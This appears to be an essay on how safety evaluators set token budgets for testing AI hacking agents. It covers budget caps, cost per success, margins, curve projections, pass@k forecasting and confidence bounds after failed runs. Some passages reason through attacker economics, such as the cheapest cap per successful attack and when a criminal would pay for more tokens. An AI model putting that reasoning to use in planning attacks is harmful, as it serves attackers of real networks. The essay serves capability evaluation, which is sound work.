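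An evaluator can narrow that range by repeating only the runs that hit the cap. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) did this in a test of whether agents could turn their abilities into cheaper, reusable software. A 5M-token cap had stopped 21 of the 60 runs. When those 21 were repeated and the agents were allowed to exceed the cap, the number of results clearly below the original model's performance fell only from 48 to 47. Repeating a run gives the agent a second chance as well as a larger budget, so saving the stopped run and resuming it would be better.

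### How large is large enough?

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it aims to find by checking whether a model has stopped getting further with more compute. This would let evaluators use less compute on models that stall early and more on those that keep improving. It would also help them tell a model that lacks a skill from one that needs more tokens.

The result depends on how the evaluator defines reach. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two runs solve it, which rules out single lucky successes. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each run, the task has only an 8% chance of meeting this standard in five runs. An attacker who kept retrying would probably still solve it. Reach can therefore stop rising in a small test even though the model can occasionally do something dangerous.

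A second problem is that a curve can flatten and then rise again. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are easy and half are hard. With each additional million tokens, the agent has a 50% chance of solving an easy task it hasn't yet solved, and a 0.05% chance of solving an unsolved hard one.

| Budget | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 99.9% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
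| 20M | 100% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 39.4% | 69.7% |

Between 10M and 20M tokens, the average grows at just under 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues would class the remaining growth as weak. Yet an attacker with a budget of 1 billion tokens would solve 39% of the hard tasks. If a 50M-token run costs $10, or $0.20 per million tokens, each attempt would cost the attacker at most $200.

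Zhao proves that a typical time-horizon curve can come from tasks on which the agent's risk of failure stays constant as the work goes on, even if the average risk appears to decline. Similarly, the curve in the invented example flattens because the easy tasks run out, not because the agent gets worse at the hard ones. An evaluator who finds a plateau should therefore check whether the unsolved tasks still show signs of progress before deciding that a larger budget would be uninformative.

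### The cheapest success

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. This cost should be high under a very low cap, because few runs succeed. It should fall as the cap rises, then rise again as more of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on subsets of their difficult challenges. They suggest that evaluators look for the cap with the lowest cost per success, which they say can "maximise capability estimation without overspending".

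The lowest point is useful for estimating the price of an attack, but it can be a poor guide to capability, as in AISI's example of a model that goes from 5% success at 2M tokens to 30% at 50M. The table assumes that the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget and, for simplicity, that each run uses its whole budget.

| Cap | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2M | 5% | 40M |
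| 3M | 8% | 37M |
| 10M | 17.5% | 57M |
| 50M | 30% | 167M |

An attacker uses the fewest tokens per success, on average, with a cap of around 3M tokens per run, even though the model still fails in more than nine runs out of ten at that cap. This is close to the 2.5M cap that AISI considers too low to show what frontier models can do. The most efficient cap could be much higher on a different curve, particularly if the model never succeeds with a small budget.

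A 3M-token cap suits an attacker with thousands of similar targets, who can abandon each failure early. It also suits one who can keep retrying a single target, if the runs succeed or fail independently. Sixteen such runs would use 48M tokens and have a 74% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a single 50M-token run.

An attacker who has only one attempt at a valuable target faces a different choice. If a success is worth V to them, they should raise the cap when

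V > (extra cost per run) / (extra chance of success)

Going from 10M to 50M tokens raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, so each additional success takes 320M more tokens. That costs $64 at $0.20 per million tokens, or about $740 at the roughly $2.30 per million that GPT-6.2 Astra cost on Zero Energy. A criminal who expects to make $200,000 would gladly pay either amount, even though the average cost per success at 50M is more than four times its minimum.

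Kassianik and colleagues report that DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved Cybench challenge with a $0.80 cap and $1.45 with a $2.10 cap. These figures appear to include all three runs at each challenge, because the total for another model would otherwise exceed its cap. Dividing the total cost by the number of successful runs gives about $0.34 and $0.48. The 12 additional successes under the higher cap cost $18.45, or $1.54 each. The lower cap costs less per success, but an attacker who values each flag at more than $1.54 should choose the higher one.

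An evaluator can report both the cost of the cheapest success, which indicates when an attack becomes profitable on a large scale, and the cost of each further success, which indicates how far a more determined attacker would go.

### Setting a margin from measured gains

A margin is most useful when an evaluator can afford long runs for some models but not for every new one. The evaluator could test several earlier models at both the usual cap and a much larger budget, then add the gain they observed to the new model's capped score.

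A margin is only useful if the experiments behind it are sound. In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* introduced a checklist for its research teams. Under the checklist, teams should establish a baseline, run a pilot study, choose the type of analysis, and keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning of the agent. They should also fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and report both positive and negative results. Reporting only the techniques that worked would make any margin based on the results too large, while leaving a broken tool in place would probably make it too small.

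AISI also wants these experiments to reflect the attacker's expertise and computing resources. A margin for an amateur might cover only a larger budget and a standard scaffold, while one for a state should also cover expert prompts, custom tools and several agents working together. The checklist gives no formula for turning the results into a margin.

Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench results show how much the formula for a margin matters. When the cap rose from $0.80 to $2.10, GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 points, DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8. Adding the average gain of 10.6 points to each model's score at the lower cap would put Opus 4.8 about eight points below its measured score at the higher cap, and GPT-5.5 at an impossible 102%.

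One way to avoid this problem is to apply the margin to the odds, which are successes divided by failures. The higher cap multiplied the odds by about 1.5 for GPT-5.5, 2.0 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 2.3 for Opus 4.8, whose success rate rose from 55.6% to 74.4%. These multipliers are much closer together than the gains in percentage points. Applying the largest one to GPT-5.5's score of 91.5% at the lower cap gives 96%, two points above its actual score of 94% at the higher cap.

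But multiplying the odds doesn't help when a model scores zero, because the result is still zero. This is a serious weakness, since a margin may matter most for a model that never succeeds under the cap. The evaluator then needs to estimate how high the true success rate could be before adding a margin for a larger budget.

A fixed margin also becomes outdated if newer models gain more from spending, as they did in AISI's tests. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), seems to conflict with this because it found no consistent trend in the gain per token, but it also found that the largest useful budget had grown over time. Newer models can therefore gain more from extra spending without gaining more per token. Suppose two models each gain 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but the older one stops improving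 at 10M and the newer one at 100M. Starting from a cap of 2.5M, the older model gains 6 points and the newer one gains 16. A margin based on the older model would miss most of the newer one's gain.

MIRI also found that larger models gain more per token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models benefit more on easier ones. An evaluator therefore has to derive the margin from tasks about as hard as those in the new test. For each new generation of models, the evaluator should rerun at least a sample of those tasks with a large budget and widen the margin if the gains exceed it.

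A margin for budget alone may still be much too small, because a poor scaffold may hide as much capability as a low cap. AISI's 2025 post cites research in which better elicitation was worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. MIRI estimates that matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference. Together, these figures suggest that good elicitation could be worth a 10- to 65-fold increase in the inference budget, though this is only a rough indication because they come from different studies.

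### Projecting from 50M tokens to 500M

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Cerruti argued that evaluators should treat the attacker's budget as part of the threat. A model may seem safe under test conditions but become unsafe when an attacker tries many prompts, uses other models to improve them, and directs more compute towards the approaches that work. Cerruti wants evaluators to estimate risk at several levels of effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim applies. Brown reached the same conclusion by comparing costs. He said that typical safety tests cost under $100, while a dedicated state could easily spend $10M on inference.

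The simplest projection continues the measured curve in a straight line. In AISI's example, going from 2M to 50M tokens is a 25-fold increase, so the gain per tenfold increase is

(30 − 5) / log10(25) ≈ 17.9 percentage points

A budget of 500M tokens would then give a success rate of about 48%. But two points aren't enough to show that the relationship is a straight line, so the next table compares the line with two other curves through the same points. On the S-shaped curve, the logarithm of the odds follows a straight line, so the success rate can't exceed 100%.

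| Shape of the curve | 2M | 50M | 500M | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau at 50M | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Straight line | 5% | 30% | 48% | 66% |
| S-shaped | 5% | 30% | 66% | 90% |

The straight line is therefore not an upper bound, even if success keeps rising smoothly. It also gives impossible success rates at the budgets Brown has in mind. If 50M tokens cost $10, the line reaches 100% at about $80,000 and 137% at $10M.

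The mix of tasks can also make the projection wrong. Suppose the model can solve only 35% of the challenges, whatever the budget. If it solves 5% at 2M tokens and 30% at 50M, the line reaches 48% at 500M, which is above that limit. The projection will instead be too low if many of the unsolved challenges need between 100M and 400M tokens, because the curve will then rise faster than the line.

Evidence from other agent tasks suggests that gains eventually slow down. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100M tokens. It compared each agent's solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results. The solutions kept improving over the whole range, but beyond the paper's "scaling inflection point", each tenfold increase in budget helped less, and starting independent sessions improved results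 more than continuing the same one. A straight line fitted before that point would have overestimated the later gains from a single session.

An evaluator can check a projection by hiding the later part of a measured curve and trying to predict it from the earlier part. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) cites the EdgeBench benchmark, which tests extrapolation over time in a similar way. For a hacking test, the evaluator could fit a curve to results up to 5M tokens and see whether it predicts the score at 50M. An accurate prediction would support extrapolating a little further, perhaps to 500M tokens, but would only weakly support extrapolating to 50 billion.

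### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Published forecasting methods are more developed for repeated attempts than for longer runs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) uses a limited sample of attempts to forecast the chance of at least one success in a much larger number. It estimates how the success rate varies across tasks and allocates more of the sample to harder tasks, because those determine how much additional attempts will raise the chance of a success.

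Such forecasts depend heavily on tasks that the model almost never solves. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that n runs per task can't generally determine the success rate over more than n attempts, however many tasks the test includes. They used a public collection of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and coding to calculate how precisely 16 attempts per problem would determine the failure rate after 1,000. That rate remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst.

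A task with no successes in 16 runs might be impossible for the model, or the model might have a 1% chance of solving it on each attempt. Sixteen runs would usually give the same result in both cases, but over 1,000 attempts the model would almost certainly solve the task if it had a 1% chance each time.

Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that avoids assuming a particular shape. Let a and b be the ends of a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks that the model fails in all n runs. For a larger number of attempts k, the bound is

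a^(k/n) ≤ share still unsolved after k attempts ≤ b

Suppose a model fails all five runs on 20 of AISI's 71 challenges. If the challenges are a random sample of similar ones, the interval for the share it would fail in five runs is about 18% to 40%. After 50 attempts, the share still unsolved could be anywhere from almost zero to 40%, so the test can't rule out that an attacker with ten times as many attempts would solve nearly every challenge. More runs per task would narrow this range much more effectively than more tasks with five runs each.

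Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* takes a different approach to estimating rare harmful responses. The researchers calculated how likely various prompts were to produce harm and found that the highest risks followed a power law as the number of prompts grew, which let them extrapolate to many more prompts than they had tested. A hacking run normally just succeeds or fails, so to use this method an evaluator would first need a comparable measure of how close each failed run came to succeeding.

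*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) is closer to the problem of capped runs. It uses them to calculate an upper limit on the budget an agent will need for a task, with a guarantee about how often the limit will hold. This helps a user who wants to know how much budget is enough, but a safety evaluator needs a lower limit, a budget below which an attack is unlikely to succeed.

AISI said in July 2026 that it was still developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. None of the methods above has established what a hacking agent would achieve in a run ten times longer than any in the test.

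### What can five failures rule out?

Even at the tested budget, a small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an agent fails n independent runs at one challenge, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table shows this limit for different numbers of runs, with the cost at $10 per run.

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Cost |
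|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $50 |
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $300 |
| 59 | 5.0% | $590 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $2,990 |

After five failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 45%. This limit applies only to the budget, scaffold and challenge tested. If the five runs failed at 50M tokens and a tenfold larger budget raised success by 17.9 percentage points, as in AISI's example, the rate at 500M tokens could be as high as about 63%.

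A suite of many challenges limits the average success rate more tightly than the rate on each challenge. If a model failed all 355 runs of AISI's 71-challenge suite, its average success rate would be below about 0.8%, but its success rate on a particular challenge could still be 45%. Evaluators should therefore spend extra runs on the few failures that matter most to a release decision, such as a realistic attack on a protected network, instead of spreading them evenly across all challenges.

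### Can evaluators afford it, and is it comparable?

The most practical objection is cost. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger security tests are becoming prohibitively expensive and that testers sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. If a connection allowed 1M tokens per minute, 355 runs of 50M tokens each would take more than 12 days, whatever the evaluator's budget.

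Evaluators can reduce the cost by reading the whole curve from one set of long runs, resuming only the runs that hit a cap, and reserving the largest budgets for the hardest tasks. MIRI also notes that the cost of running evaluations is falling. But time would still be short. Brown points out that the only way to be sure how a model will behave after a month of work is to run it for a month. Developers could help by giving outside evaluators earlier access and higher usage limits.

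The need to compare models is a better reason to include a fixed budget than to report only that budget. *CT0* deliberately gives each model one attempt, at most five steps and no extended thinking on 171 subtasks from Cybench. This makes the comparison cheap and reasonably fair. A curve can also let readers compare all the models at one shared budget, while showing how the ranking changes at others. Reporting dollars as well as tokens would let them compare the models at equal cost.

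*CT0* also calls high-budget scores "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance", which overstates what they can show. They are the highest scores particular testers obtained, and an attacker with a better scaffold might exceed them.

### False precision and the missing ceiling

A figure such as "48% at 500M tokens" can look more reliable than the measurements behind it, especially when it appears in a release decision without its assumptions. Singh and Singh propose distinguishing between direct estimates, the range of values that the data allow, and forecasts that depend on a model. In AISI's example, an evaluator could report 30% at 50M tokens as the measurement and 30% to 66% at 500M as the range covered by three possible curves. The true figure could still fall outside that range. If the forecast will affect a decision, the evaluator should also publish how well the same method predicted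 held-out results.

A developer who leaves out the projection and uses the 30% to estimate what a richer attacker could do is implicitly assuming that the curve goes flat at 50M. That assumption is as uncertain as the straight-line projection, and less cautious.

The hardest objection to answer is that no finite test can establish a ceiling. An attacker may spend more than the evaluator assumed, find a better scaffold or train the model further. AISI and Irregular have called for "accurate capability ceiling estimates", but an evaluator can only provide a limit for a described attacker. For example, they might estimate that a criminal with $10,000, a standard scaffold and no expert help is unlikely to succeed against a certain kind of network more than 10% of the time. A developer can act on such an estimate even though it doesn't cover a state with $10M. For the state, the developer may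 have to assume the model is dangerous or look for evidence other than a success rate, such as a skill the model clearly lacks.

The limit also needs a date, because the cost of a given capability can fall quickly. Brown suggests that a capability costing $1M today might cost $100 next year. The drop between the two Astra models on Zero Energy was far smaller, at 61%, but even a drop of that size would let a $10,000 limit buy more than twice as much inference. An evaluator who states the limit in dollars should therefore recalculate it whenever prices fall or a more efficient model appears.
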